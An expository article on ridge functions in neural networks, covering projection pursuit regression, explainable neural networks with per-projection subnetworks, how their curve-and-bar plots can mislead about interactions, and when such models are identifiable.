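# Ridge functions learned by neural networks: how to plot them, recover them and judge what they explain

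## Ridge functions and the plots made from them

A ridge function is a function of many inputs that depends on them only through one weighted sum. It has the form g(w·x), where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and g is a function of one variable. The weight vector w is the *direction* of the ridge function, and g is its *curve*.

Neural networks contain many ridge functions. Each neuron in the first layer is one, because it applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. This matters to people who want to know what a trained network has learned, because a ridge function of fifty inputs can be drawn with one curve and one bar chart, whereas a function of that many inputs is normally impossible to draw.

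Allan Pinkus, in *Ridge Functions*, credits the name to a 1975 paper by Logan and Shepp on computerized tomography, which reconstructs an object from measurements along parallel lines. Mathematicians had already studied the same functions for years as "plane waves".

### Why one curve is enough

For example, a ridge function with two inputs and the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) has the output g(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The points (1, 0) and (0, 0.75) have the same weighted sum, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both therefore get the output g(0.6), whatever the curve g is. So does every other point on the straight line through them, such as (0.36, 0.48). Moving along that line changes both inputs but not the output. The function's graph over the plane looks like a sheet of corrugated iron, which bends in one direction and is straight in the other.

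With n inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat set of n − 1 dimensions, and the function is constant on each one. The vector w and the graph of g therefore determine the whole function.

The length and sign of w are arbitrary. Doubling every weight and stretching the curve to twice its width gives the same function, and so does flipping the sign of every weight and mirroring the curve left to right. Many authors fix the length of w at 1, as in the example (0.36 + 0.64 = 1).

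### Reading the plot

The basic plot has two panels. One shows the curve, with the weighted sum on the horizontal axis and the contribution to the output on the vertical axis. The other is a bar chart of the weights in w, with one bar per input. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo used this layout in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018) for their explainable neural network (xNN), which they built so that a reader can read its curves directly from it.

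To get an output from the plot, a reader computes the weighted sum using the weights shown by the bars, finds it on the horizontal axis and reads off the height of the curve. A small increase δ in input j moves the weighted sum by wⱼδ, so the output changes by roughly wⱼδ times the slope of the curve at that point. Suppose g(z) = z² in the example above. At z = 0.6 the slope is 1.2, so raising x₁ by 0.1 adds about 0.072 to the output and raising x₂ by 0.1 adds about 0.096. The size and sign of both effects depend on the slope, but their ratio stays at 3 to 4 wherever the slope isn't zero, so the bars alone show the relative effects of the inputs.

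The bars are comparable only if the inputs are on a common scale. For example, comparing a weight on income in dollars with a weight on age in years requires standardizing both inputs first.

A real case comes from the statisticians Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, the report that introduced the method of that name (the journal version appeared in 1981). They had 213 observations of suspended particles in the air of San Jose, with five weather inputs, each rescaled to median zero and interquartile range one. The first direction they found has a weight of 0.83 on wind speed, −0.55 on temperature, 0.10 on the afternoon wind direction and zero on the rest. They read it with the signs reversed, as temperature minus wind speed. Pollution is roughly constant at low values of this indicator and climbs in a nearly straight line at high ones. ("Minus" rounds things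 off a little, since wind counts for half as much again as temperature.)

Because that curve bends, the effect of wind depends on temperature, which the bars alone don't show. More wind lowers pollution on the steep part of the curve but changes nothing on the flat part, and temperature helps determine which part a given day falls on. When the effect of one input depends on the value of another, the two inputs have an *interaction*. For a smooth ridge function, the strength of the interaction between inputs j and k is the mixed second derivative, wⱼwₖg″(w·x). It is nonzero exactly where both inputs have nonzero weights and the curve bends.

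### Sums of ridge functions

One curve is rarely enough for real data. An *additive index model* adds several ridge functions, each with its own direction and its own curve:

$$f(x) = \mu + g_1(w_1\cdot x) + g_2(w_2\cdot x) + \dots + g_K(w_K\cdot x)$$

The constant μ sets the overall level. A plot of such a model has K rows, each a copy of the basic plot, and the model's output is the sum of the heights read from the rows.

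Several familiar models are special cases. With K = 1, the model is a *single-index model*, which applies one curve to one weighted sum. If every direction has only one nonzero weight, each curve takes one raw input and the result is an *additive model*, which needs no bar charts. If every curve is also a straight line, the result is linear regression. Statisticians also use a generalized version that passes the total through a known function, for instance to keep a predicted probability between 0 and 1.

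Additive models are the easiest of these to read, but they cannot express interactions. Friedman and Stuetzle illustrated this with the simplest interaction there is, the product x₁x₂. No sum of a curve in x₁ and a curve in x₂ equals the product. Two ridge functions with mixed directions do it exactly:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.5, which equals x₁x₂. The plot has two rows. One shows an upward parabola beside two equal bars, and the other shows a downward parabola beside two bars of opposite sign. A reader who doesn't know the identity could easily miss that these two simple rows together represent multiplication.

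Persi Diaconis and Mehrdad Shahshahani proved in 1984 that sums of this form can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough curves. A good approximation is therefore evidence that the function is simple only if the approximation uses few curves.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A neural network with one hidden layer of r neurons and one output computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \alpha_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + \theta_i)$$

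where σ is the activation function, the same for every neuron, and training sets the weights wᵢ, the offsets θᵢ and the output weights αᵢ. Every term is a ridge function, as Pinkus points out, so the whole network is an additive index model. The curve of neuron i is αᵢσ(t + θᵢ).

The designer picks the shape of that curve before training starts. Training can only shift it sideways, stretch it or turn it upside down. With the common activation max(0, t), every neuron's plot shows the same hinge, flat on one side and a straight slope on the other. Hwang, Li and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*, contrast an ordinary network trained by back-propagation, which is fully parametric, with projection pursuit, which estimates the unknown curves from the data.

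So we can plot a one-hidden-layer network completely, one neuron at a time, but the plots are usually not worth looking at because 300 neurons just give 300 hinges. Richer shapes appear when several neurons share a direction, because their hinges then add up to one curve. For example, max(0, t) + max(0, −t) makes the V-shape |t|. Ordinary training doesn't force neurons to share a direction. Deeper networks feed the outputs of neurons into further neurons, and in general they are not sums of a few ridge functions of the original inputs.

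### Fitting curves and directions

Friedman and Stuetzle were working on regression, not neural networks. The standard way to estimate an unknown function, averaging the responses of nearby data points, fails when there are many inputs. If the data are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, a neighborhood that holds 10% of them has to span about 80% of the range of every input, so the points being averaged are not close together. Averaging along a single weighted sum of the inputs avoids this problem because the points are dense on a line.

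Their method, projection pursuit regression, builds the sum one ridge function at a time:

1. Start with the responses, centered at zero, as the residuals (the part still to explain).
2. For a trial direction w, sort the data points by w·x and draw a smooth curve through the residuals in that order. Score the direction by the fraction of the remaining variance that its curve explains.
3. Search over directions for the best score. Each trial direction gets a fresh curve of its own.
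4. If the best score falls below a threshold (0.1 in their examples), stop. Otherwise keep the direction and its curve, subtract the curve from the residuals and return to step 2.

After adding a new term, their program also readjusts the earlier curves, a step called *backfitting*. In a particle physics example with nine ridge functions, the first curve changed substantially after the later ones were added. Each curve in such a plot is fitted given the others, so a reader shouldn't interpret it alone.

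Pinkus (1997), in *Approximating By Ridge Functions*, sets out the mathematics behind the inner step. For a fixed direction w, the least-squares curve at each value c is the average of the target function over the hyperplane w·x = c. Fitting this curve reduces the squared error by exactly the curve's squared size, so the best direction is the one whose averages vary the most. Take the product x₁x₂ on the square from −1 to 1. Its average over every line of constant x₁ is zero, so the curve for that direction is flat. Its average over lines of constant x₁ + x₂ runs from −1/3 in the middle to 1 at the corners. The search should therefore pick out the diagonals, and it did when Friedman and Stuetzle tried it on 200 noisy observations. The program returned the directions (0.71, 0.70) and (0.72, −0.69), close to the exact components of ±0.707, and rejected a third direction.

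This procedure is greedy, meaning that it adds the best next term without searching for the best set of K terms together. Pinkus reports that the error still goes to zero as terms accumulate, even if each search finds a direction only within a fixed fraction of the best. Friedman (1985), in *Classification and Multiple Regression Through Projection Pursuit*, moved to a more thorough scheme. For each term, it fixes the direction and refits the curve, then fixes the curve and improves the direction by one step of Gauss–Newton, a standard numerical method. It cycles through all the terms until the error stops falling, which can happen at a local minimum.

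Current methods drop the one-at-a-time construction. Peng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models*, write each curve as a weighted sum of a few known functions, so that a curve becomes a short list of coefficients. They then take a small downhill step on all the coefficients, a small downhill step on all the directions, rescale the directions to length 1, and repeat. They compared this with a stage-wise program on 2,000 simulated observations. With 50 inputs and 10 curves the new method took 1.25 seconds against 4.34, and its mean squared error in the function was 0.0119 against 0.0594. (On a small problem with 4 inputs and 2 curves the old program was faster.)

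Both methods found the directions almost exactly in the small problem but poorly in the large one. Their errors in the large problem averaged 1.30 for the new method and 1.39 for the old, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 means a direction at right angles to the true one. So a fit can have an error well below the noise in the data (variance 0.05 here) and still produce bar charts that are mostly wrong.

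### What "transparent" could mean

Because of results like that, we need to ask what a plot of learned curves represents. It could show the function the model computes, or the real-world process that produced the data. More ambitiously, someone might take it as an account of the model's reasoning, meaning the steps it takes from input to output.

The claim about the function is the most modest. If the model is a sum of ridge functions, the plots show the whole model, and anyone can check them by using them to compute its outputs. A survey of language model designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the term "functional transparency" for such architectures, including additive models and networks whose learned curves can be plotted directly. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also treats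 interpretability as mainly a matter of the model's form, independent of the data and of any knowledge about the subject. On this view, the San Jose plot is a correct picture of the fitted formula even if the formula describes the air poorly.

It can fit closely without being a good guide to the air, because that depends on the process that generated the data. In 1985, for example, Friedman generated 200 random triangles and had his program predict, from the three side lengths, the ratio of each triangle's area to the area of the circle through its corners. On these noise-free data, four ridge functions accounted for 99.88% of the variance, and the two most important directions were close to combinations of sides that appear in the true formula. Even so, Friedman thought it unlikely that anyone could guess the formula from the four curves. Vaughan and colleagues use "explainability" for a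 description of what the network computes and "model recoverability" for getting back the mechanism that generated the data. They add that in practice the user never knows how much model recoverability a given network has.

Ordinary networks are harder to interpret than ridge functions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that their weights and activation functions correspond to nothing in the phenomenon, and that a large weight may have a positive, negative or neutral effect depending on the rest of the model. In a ridge function, a weight has a definite effect once the curve is known, but "temperature minus wind speed" may be a real quantity in the atmosphere or just a convenient axis. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the data-generating process before the model, so that an analyst can notice where the two differ.

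Curves drawn from a network's outputs alone cannot show which steps the network takes to compute them. Suppose two programs both return x₁x₂. One multiplies its inputs. The other squares their sum and their difference, subtracts the second square from the first, and divides by four. Their outputs agree everywhere, so the same pair of parabolas correctly represents both functions, but it matches the steps of only the program that squares. Knowing the architecture helps but is not enough. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network whose layout mirrors the parts of an algorithm need not carry out that algorithm after training, because the computation also depends on the learned parameters. Finding out which steps a network takes therefore requires examining its internal computation.

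## A network built so that its curves can be read

An ordinary network with one hidden layer can form a more complex curve along a direction only if several neurons happen to share that direction. Vaughan and colleagues built this sharing into their explainable neural network (xNN), which divides its neurons into groups and gives every neuron in a group the same weighted sum of the inputs. The neurons in each group can together form one curve of almost any shape, which a reader can plot.

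The design came out of a bank's model risk department. Banking regulators require a model's relationships to agree with business knowledge and stress-test models to include the key economic variables. A modeler can't easily show from the weights of a fully connected network that it meets either requirement.

### From inputs to output

An xNN computes its output in three steps:

1. The *projection layer* has K nodes. Node k computes the weighted sum wₖ·x of all the inputs and passes it on unchanged.
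2. Each weighted sum goes into its own *subnetwork*, a small neural network with one input and one output. Subnetwork k turns the number wₖ·x into the number hₖ(wₖ·x).
3. The *combination layer* multiplies each subnetwork's output by a weight γₖ, adds up the results and adds a constant μ.

The whole network therefore computes

$$f(x) = \mu + \gamma_1 h_1(w_1\cdot x) + \gamma_2 h_2(w_2\cdot x) + \dots + \gamma_K h_K(w_K\cdot x)$$

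This is an additive index model whose curves are gₖ = γₖhₖ. It has this form only if no subnetwork feeds into another. If one did, the output of the receiving subnetwork would depend on two weighted sums and would have to be plotted as a surface instead of a curve.

The inside of a subnetwork matters much less. Vaughan and colleagues found that two hidden layers with a smooth activation function such as tanh were enough, with 25 and 10 neurons or even 12 and 6. The smaller version has 109 weights and offsets. Nobody has to interpret them, because plotting the subnetwork's output over a range of inputs gives the curve.

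Projection pursuit regression adds its curves one at a time. Training an xNN adjusts all the directions, curves and output weights together, by gradient descent on small batches of data. The data therefore don't have to fit in memory, and the training can run on graphics processors. The derivatives of the finished network are also easy to compute. The effect of a small change in input j is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k\, w_{kj}\, h_k'(w_k\cdot x)$$

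where wₖⱼ is the weight of input j in direction k.

The same design is still in use under other names. In *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) study networks that first project the inputs and then learn a curve for each projection.

### Penalties that remove bars and curves

The designer chooses K before training, usually without knowing how many curves the data call for. With 20 subnetworks and 50 inputs, the plot would have 20 curves and 1,000 bars, which is too much to read. Vaughan and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty, meaning a penalty on absolute values, to the weights in the projection layer and in the combination layer. Training then minimizes

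$$\text{prediction error} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{k}\sum_{j} |w_{kj}| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{k} |\gamma_k|$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. An L1 penalty costs the same per unit of weight however small the weight already is. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 saves as much as cutting it from 1.02 to 1.01, so training pushes a weight toward zero unless the weight lowers the prediction error by more than it costs. (A penalty on squared weights fades near zero and tends to leave many small weights behind.) The penalty on the wₖⱼ removes single bars from the plot, and the penalty on the γₖ removes whole rows.

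However, the scale of each curve is arbitrary. Halving γₖ and doubling the last layer of subnetwork k halves the penalty on γₖ without changing the function. Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that the γₖ are not identifiable, but keep them because they help to select the number of curves. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, fix the scale by normalizing the output of every subnetwork to mean zero and variance one.

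They also point out that gradient training shrinks small weights without making them exactly zero, unlike the usual L1 methods for linear regression. So they add a pruning step. They rank the curves by |γₖ|, keep the largest ones that together make up 95% or 99% of the total, and set the others to zero. Then they briefly retrain the remaining curves with their directions held fixed.

### Two plots of the same network

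Vaughan and colleagues plot a trained xNN in two ways. The *ridge-function plot* has one row per subnetwork, with the scaled curve γₖhₖ on the left and bars for wₖ on the right. The curves include γₖ, so they are all in the units of the output, and a reader can see which ones change the output most. Bars in different rows can't be compared this way because the 2018 design doesn't fix the length of wₖ, so a row with short bars can have a steep curve.

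The *conditional-effect plot* has one row per input. For input j, it holds all the other inputs at zero and shows

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k h_k(w_{kj}x_j)$$

as a bold line, with a dotted line for each subnetwork's share. Bars beside it show the weight of input j in every subnetwork. Analysts usually standardize the inputs first, so zero is the average, and the bold line shows how the output varies with input j for a case that is average in every other respect.

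Their first simulation shows both plots at their simplest. They drew five independent inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and generated the response as

$$y = x_1 + \tfrac12(3x_2^2 - 1) + \tfrac12(5x_3^3 - 3x_3)$$

The three terms are the first three Legendre polynomials (a line, a parabola and a cubic), and they have similar ranges. The inputs x₄ and x₅ have no effect. The xNN had five subnetworks, each connected to all five inputs, and the researchers tuned only the penalty strengths.

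After training, three subnetworks each had a nonzero weight on only one input. One had the cubic curve on x₃, another the parabola on x₂, and the third the line on x₁. The penalty had switched off the other two subnetworks. Of the 25 weights in the projection layer, 3 were nonzero. The conditional-effect plot showed the same three curves, plus flat lines for x₄ and x₅.

This is an easy test because the true function is additive and, going by the formula, free of noise, so an ordinary additive model would have been enough. Unlike an additive model, the xNN could have mixed the inputs, but the penalties led it to a solution that kept them separate.

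### A product of two inputs

The next simulation includes an interaction. Vaughan and colleagues drew six inputs in the same way and used

$$y = \tfrac12\left(x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3x_4\right) + 0.3x_5^2 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with standard deviation 0.05 and x₆ has no effect. They trained an xNN with 20 subnetworks. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.0028. The noise alone contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, which is the lowest error that any model can expect.

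Five of the 20 subnetworks stayed active. One learned a line, mainly in x₁, and two learned parabolas for x₂ and x₅. The remaining two learned parabolas in mixtures of x₃ and x₄, with equal weights in one direction and weights of opposite sign in the other. Together they make the product, by the same identity that Friedman and Stuetzle used:

$$0.5x_3x_4 = 0.125(x_3+x_4)^2 - 0.125(x_3-x_4)^2$$

(Other pairs of directions would also work.) So the ridge-function plot contains the whole formula.

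The conditional-effect plot is flat for both x₃ and x₄, even though both inputs matter. When x₄ is held at zero, the two parabolas become 0.125x₃² and −0.125x₃², and they cancel at every value of x₃. The derivative shows what the flat line hides. From the two parabolas, the effect of a small change in x₃ is

$$0.25(x_3+x_4) - 0.25(x_3-x_4) = 0.5x_4$$

Raising x₃ increases the output when x₄ is positive and decreases it when x₄ is negative. It has no effect when x₄ is zero, which is the only value the plot uses. If the plot held x₄ at 0.5 instead, the line for x₃ would have a slope of 0.25.

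The missing effect, the product, contributes 0.028 of the response's noise-free variance of about 0.141, or a fifth. Averaging over x₄ instead of fixing it wouldn't help here, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives the general rule that, if the inputs are independent, adding up averaged one-input curves loses exactly the share of the model's variance that isn't additive.

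A flat bold line means that an input has no effect when the others are zero. A reader should look at the rest of the input's row before dismissing it. For x₃, the bars show two nonzero weights, and the dotted lines are two parabolas that mirror each other.

### A close fit to a different formula

Vaughan and colleagues chose their last simulation so that the xNN could not represent it exactly:

$$y = \exp(x_1)\cdot\sin(x_2) + \varepsilon$$

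The noise has standard deviation 0.1, and two other inputs, x₃ and x₄, have no effect. No finite sum of ridge functions equals exp(x₁)·sin(x₂). The xNN had ten subnetworks, and its error on held-out data was 0.0122, compared with a noise floor of 0.01.

It reached this error with only two curves:

$$f(x) \approx g_2(-0.43x_1 + 0.33x_2) + g_5(0.46x_1 + 0.34x_2)$$

Two curves are nearly enough, probably because exp(x₁)·sin(x₂) is close to x₂ + x₁x₂ when both inputs are small. Two curves in these directions can produce both terms. Their linear parts can add up to x₂, and their quadratic parts can form the product x₁x₂, as in the previous simulation. Only the smaller, higher-order terms are left to approximate.

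Another subnetwork had a small nonzero weight on x₃, but its curve was constant at zero. Vaughan and colleagues attributed this to slightly weak penalties. It also shows why the bars can't be interpreted without the curve beside them.

The conditional-effect plot can again hide a variable's influence. With x₂ held at zero, sin(x₂) is zero, so the true effect of x₁ is flat, even though x₁ multiplies sin(x₂) by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72.

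The two curves reproduce this network's predictions but don't show how the data arose. Both directions mix x₁ and x₂, so no row has an exponential in x₁ or a sine in x₂. Vaughan and colleagues call such a network explainable but low in model recoverability, whereas the network that learned the product is high in both. They describe recoverability as a spectrum, and an xNN can be explainable anywhere on it.

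Prediction error doesn't show where on that spectrum a network falls. In the product simulation, the error above the noise floor is 0.0003, compared with a variance of 0.141 in the noise-free response. In the exponential-sine simulation, the corresponding figures are 0.0022 and 0.494. Only one of the two networks has the right formula, although both have errors below half a percent of the noise-free variance.

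Recovery can fail even when the data come from a sum of ridge functions. Yang and colleagues tested the original xNN on data generated from four such functions. The ten inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the noise had variance 1. With 10,000 observations, the network's average error was 1.005, close to the minimum of 1 set by the noise. Yet in the fit they plotted, the network had split the most important curve, a sine, into two similar curves with correlated directions. A reader of that plot would probably have mistaken this single effect for two.

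More data can help if the form of the model is right. In simulations with four inputs and two true curves, Peng and colleagues measured how far the fitted directions were from the true ones, on the same scale from 0 to 2 as in their comparison with the stage-wise program. The average error was 0.42 with 400 observations, 0.05 with 2,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. (They fitted the curves without subnetworks, but the model class is the same.)

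With real data, nobody knows whether the fitted form is right. *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (Chen, Vaughan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by members of the Wells Fargo team, notes that analysts can rarely reconstruct the exact form of an underlying model from data, and that the fitted form depends on the architecture. One of its examples is log(x₁ + x₂), which a sum of one curve in x₁ and one curve in x₂ approximates very well over suitable ranges. An xNN could represent the same function with one logarithmic curve and two equal bars. The predictions would hardly differ, but the plot of the sum would show two separate effects, while the xNN's plot would show a single combined quantity.

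Vaughan and colleagues add that recovery isn't always desirable, because a very complex process may be harder to understand than an additive approximation to it. That is reasonable for a bank that has to explain its model's decisions. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what changing an input would do in the real world, because that depends on the process rather than the model.

### Using an xNN as a surrogate

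An xNN can also describe a model that has no readable structure, such as a large ensemble of decision trees. The analyst runs this *base model* on a set of inputs and trains the xNN to reproduce its predictions instead of the observed responses. The xNN is then a surrogate whose curves describe the base model.

Vaughan and colleagues compare this to the study of computer experiments, where statisticians fit simple models to the output of complicated physical simulations. They also cite earlier work on distillation, which trains a simpler "student" model on the predictions of a "teacher". *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) describes the approach with additive students. If the teacher contains an interaction, an additive student can learn only the part that a sum of one-input curves can reproduce. For the product x₃x₄ with independent inputs centered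 at zero, that part is zero. An xNN student has an advantage here because its directions can mix inputs, so it could represent the product with two parabolas.

The distinction between explaining and recovering applies again, with the base model in place of the real-world process. The plots are exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate may produce similar predictions to the base model using a different formula. The analyst is in a better position than before because they can run both models on new inputs and measure the surrogate's fidelity.

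A simple base model is easy to approximate with a surrogate. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) reports a simulation with 100,000 observations from an additive formula, in which an additive surrogate explained 99.8% of the variance in a boosted-tree model's predictions.

A surrogate can match its base model closely and still describe the data poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions. On the actual costs, the network accounted for 87% of the variance, a linear model trained directly on the costs for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%. So the surrogate missed the part of the network that made it better than a linear model. An xNN can fit curves that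 Eshbaugh's linear surrogates cannot, but any surrogate simpler than its base model carries the same risk when it is trained on that model's predictions.

### What the 2018 paper left untested

Vaughan and colleagues proposed using an xNN as a surrogate but didn't try it. They left it to future work to compare an xNN's predictive accuracy with that of boosted trees and unconstrained networks, and to measure how much accuracy it loses as a surrogate. Their three simulations each used at most six inputs, all independent, and they showed one trained network for each. They didn't give the number of observations, use real data or ask anyone to read the plots.

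Yang and colleagues later compared the original xNN's predictions with those of an ordinary network with two hidden layers. They used six formulas with correlated inputs, four of which are not sums of ridge functions. With 10,000 observations, the xNN had a lower error on five of the six. The differences were small, the largest being 1.005 against 1.023. On these problems, at least, the restricted architecture barely reduced accuracy.

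The results on real data are also mostly close. Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, trained an xNN to predict which US mortgages carried unusually high interest rates. Chen and colleagues tested their AxNN, which combines many small additive networks and xNNs, on mortgage defaults, particle collisions and hourly bicycle rentals. The table gives the results for the AxNN version that averages its component networks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5. R² is the share of variance that a model accounts for.

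| Task | Measure | Readable network | Ordinary network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priced mortgages | AUC | 0.868 (xNN) | 0.871 | 0.828 |
| Mortgage defaults | AUC | 0.847 (AxNN) | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Particle collisions | AUC | 0.905 (AxNN) | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Bicycle rentals | R² | 0.925 (AxNN) | 0.867 | 0.923 |

Only the first row is a test of a single xNN. Chen and colleagues moved to an ensemble partly because an xNN needs careful tuning, which takes a lot of computation. Gill and colleagues found their xNNs highly sensitive to the starting weights and the batch size. Two training runs on the same data might therefore give readers different plots.

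The ensemble is harder to read because J xNNs with K curves each produce J × K curves on top of the additive part. To make this manageable, Chen and colleagues ignore every projection weight below a threshold, which they recommend setting between 0.15 and 0.3. They then add up all the curves that involve the same set of inputs. This leaves one curve for each input's separate effect and one combined function for each interaction. A function of two inputs can be drawn as a contour map, but the bicycle data also produced some minor interactions among five inputs, which no single plot can show.

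Gill and colleagues' single xNNs show how much a reader can learn from the original plots. They first tested one on a known formula that contains a parabola in x₃, a linear part in which x₄ counts twice as much as x₅, and the sine of a product of x₁ and x₂. The xNN recovered the parabola and roughly the two-to-one ratio, but it spread the sine over three subnetworks, none of which shows the product by itself.

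On the mortgage data, seven of the ten subnetworks had large output weights. Kim Montgomery, one of the authors, writes in *Summary of a Responsible Machine Learning Workflow* (2020) that the curves were mostly piecewise linear and that their inputs were relatively complicated combinations of the original variables. One direction was almost entirely income, so its row can be read like an ordinary one-input plot. Another had large weights on the loan-to-value ratio, the length of the introductory rate period, and a marker for loans without one. Its curve is just as easy to draw, but a mortgage lender would have no name for the quantity on its horizontal axis.

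## Why one function can have several pictures, and how constraints choose one

Two xNNs trained on the same data can have different plots, partly because their starting weights are random. Another reason is that two networks can compute exactly the same function with different curves and bars, so a reader could mistake an arbitrary feature of a plot for something the model has learned. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the function it computes determines its directions and curves, up to trivial changes of sign, scale and offset.

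### The many ways to split a product

The product of two inputs equals a difference of two parabolas for any positive numbers a and b:

$$x_1x_2 = c\,(ax_1+bx_2)^2 - c\,(ax_1-bx_2)^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{4ab}$$

When we expand the squares, the x₁² and x₂² terms cancel and the cross terms add up to 4abc·x₁x₂, which equals x₁x₂ because 4abc = 1. With a = b = 1/√2, c is 1/2 and both rows of the plot have bars of equal length. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, c is about 0.521. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the weighted sums are 1.0 and 0.2, and 0.521 × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.5, which matches x₁x₂.

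Both plots show an upward and a downward parabola, but in the (0.6, 0.8) plot the bar for x₂ is a third longer than the bar for x₁. A reader might conclude that the model depends more on x₂, although the function treats the two inputs identically. More data wouldn't help choose between the plots, because both give the same prediction for every input.

### When the function fixes its curves

Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proved that most sums of ridge functions don't have this problem. As Yang and colleagues restate the theorem, a function fixes its directions and curves if three conditions hold:

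- The directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- At most one curve is a straight line, and its direction is at right angles to all the others.
- At most one curve is quadratic.

The independence condition rules out tilting the curves in ways that leave the function unchanged. Without it, a model could have curves in x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ to the first curve and x₂ to the second, and subtracting x₁ + x₂ from the third, would change all three curves but not the function. This could turn a rising curve into a falling one. The condition also means the model can't have more curves than inputs.

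Straight lines are a problem because they merge. Two linear curves add up to a single linear function, which we can divide again in endless ways. Yang and colleagues give the example of x₁, which is also the sum of ½(x₁ + x₂) and ½(x₁ − x₂). Even a lone straight line can exchange slope with the other curves:

$$x_1^2 + x_2 = (x_1^2 + x_1) + (x_2 - x_1)$$

On the left, the straight line has a bar for x₂ only. On the right, it also has a negative bar for x₁, and the parabola has shifted sideways to compensate. If the line's direction must be perpendicular to the parabola's, only the version on the left is allowed.

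Second derivatives show what is special about quadratic curves. The second derivatives of a sum of ridge functions form the matrix

$$H(x) = \sum_k g_k''(w_k\cdot x)\, w_k w_k^{\top}$$

If curve k is neither linear nor quadratic, its second derivative varies. Because the directions are independent, we can move x so that only wₖ·x changes. The function's matrix of second derivatives then changes by a multiple of wₖwₖᵀ, which reveals the direction wₖ. A quadratic curve has a constant second derivative, so it adds the same matrix everywhere. If there are two quadratic curves, many different pairs of curves and directions can add up to the same constant matrix. Yuan also showed that even when a model has several quadratic curves, the function still determines all the other curves and their directions.

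The theorem assumes that the trivial changes have already been ruled out. *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* (2014) rules them out by requiring every curve to equal zero at zero and the absolute weights in each direction to add up to 1. For some types of curve, it also requires the first nonzero weight to be positive.

Multiplication, the simplest interaction, needs two quadratic curves, and the theorem excludes that case. Vaughan and colleagues trained a network on a formula with x₂², x₅² and x₃x₄, and it learned four parabolas. Their directions were easy to read, but other directions could have represented the same function.

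### What perpendicular directions settle

Yang and colleagues showed that weaker conditions are enough if all the directions are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Still, at most one curve can be a straight line, but any number can be quadratic as long as their quadratic coefficients are all different.

Their proof uses eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix stretches without turning. Write the quadratic part of the function as α₁(w₁·x)² + … + αₘ(wₘ·x)² and collect the coefficients in the matrix

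$$U = \alpha_1 w_1w_1^{\top} + \dots + \alpha_m w_mw_m^{\top}$$

Because wⱼ·wᵢ = 0 whenever j ≠ i, multiplying U by wᵢ removes every term except the i-th and leaves Uwᵢ = αᵢwᵢ. Each direction wᵢ is therefore an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue αᵢ. The function determines U, and a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of unit eigenvectors, apart from their signs.

For the product x₁x₂, U has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so only the split with equal bars satisfies the constraint. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are not at right angles, since their dot product is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

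The argument fails for x₁² + x₂². Here U is the identity matrix, every vector is an eigenvector, and any perpendicular pair will do. For example,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = (0.6x_1+0.8x_2)^2 + (0.8x_1-0.6x_2)^2$$

The left side is an additive model with one bar per row, while the right side looks like two mixtures of the inputs. The same can happen with interactions. The matrix of the quadratic form x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, each repeated twice, so an equally exact plot could mix all four inputs in every row, even though the formula never multiplies x₁ by x₃.

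Nearly equal coefficients are also a problem, because a small change in the function can greatly change the picture. The function 1.02x₁² + x₂² has a unique perpendicular picture with one bar per row. Adding 0.02x₁x₂, a change too small to detect with most data sets, turns both directions by 22.5 degrees, and the bars in the first row go from (1, 0) to (0.92, 0.38).

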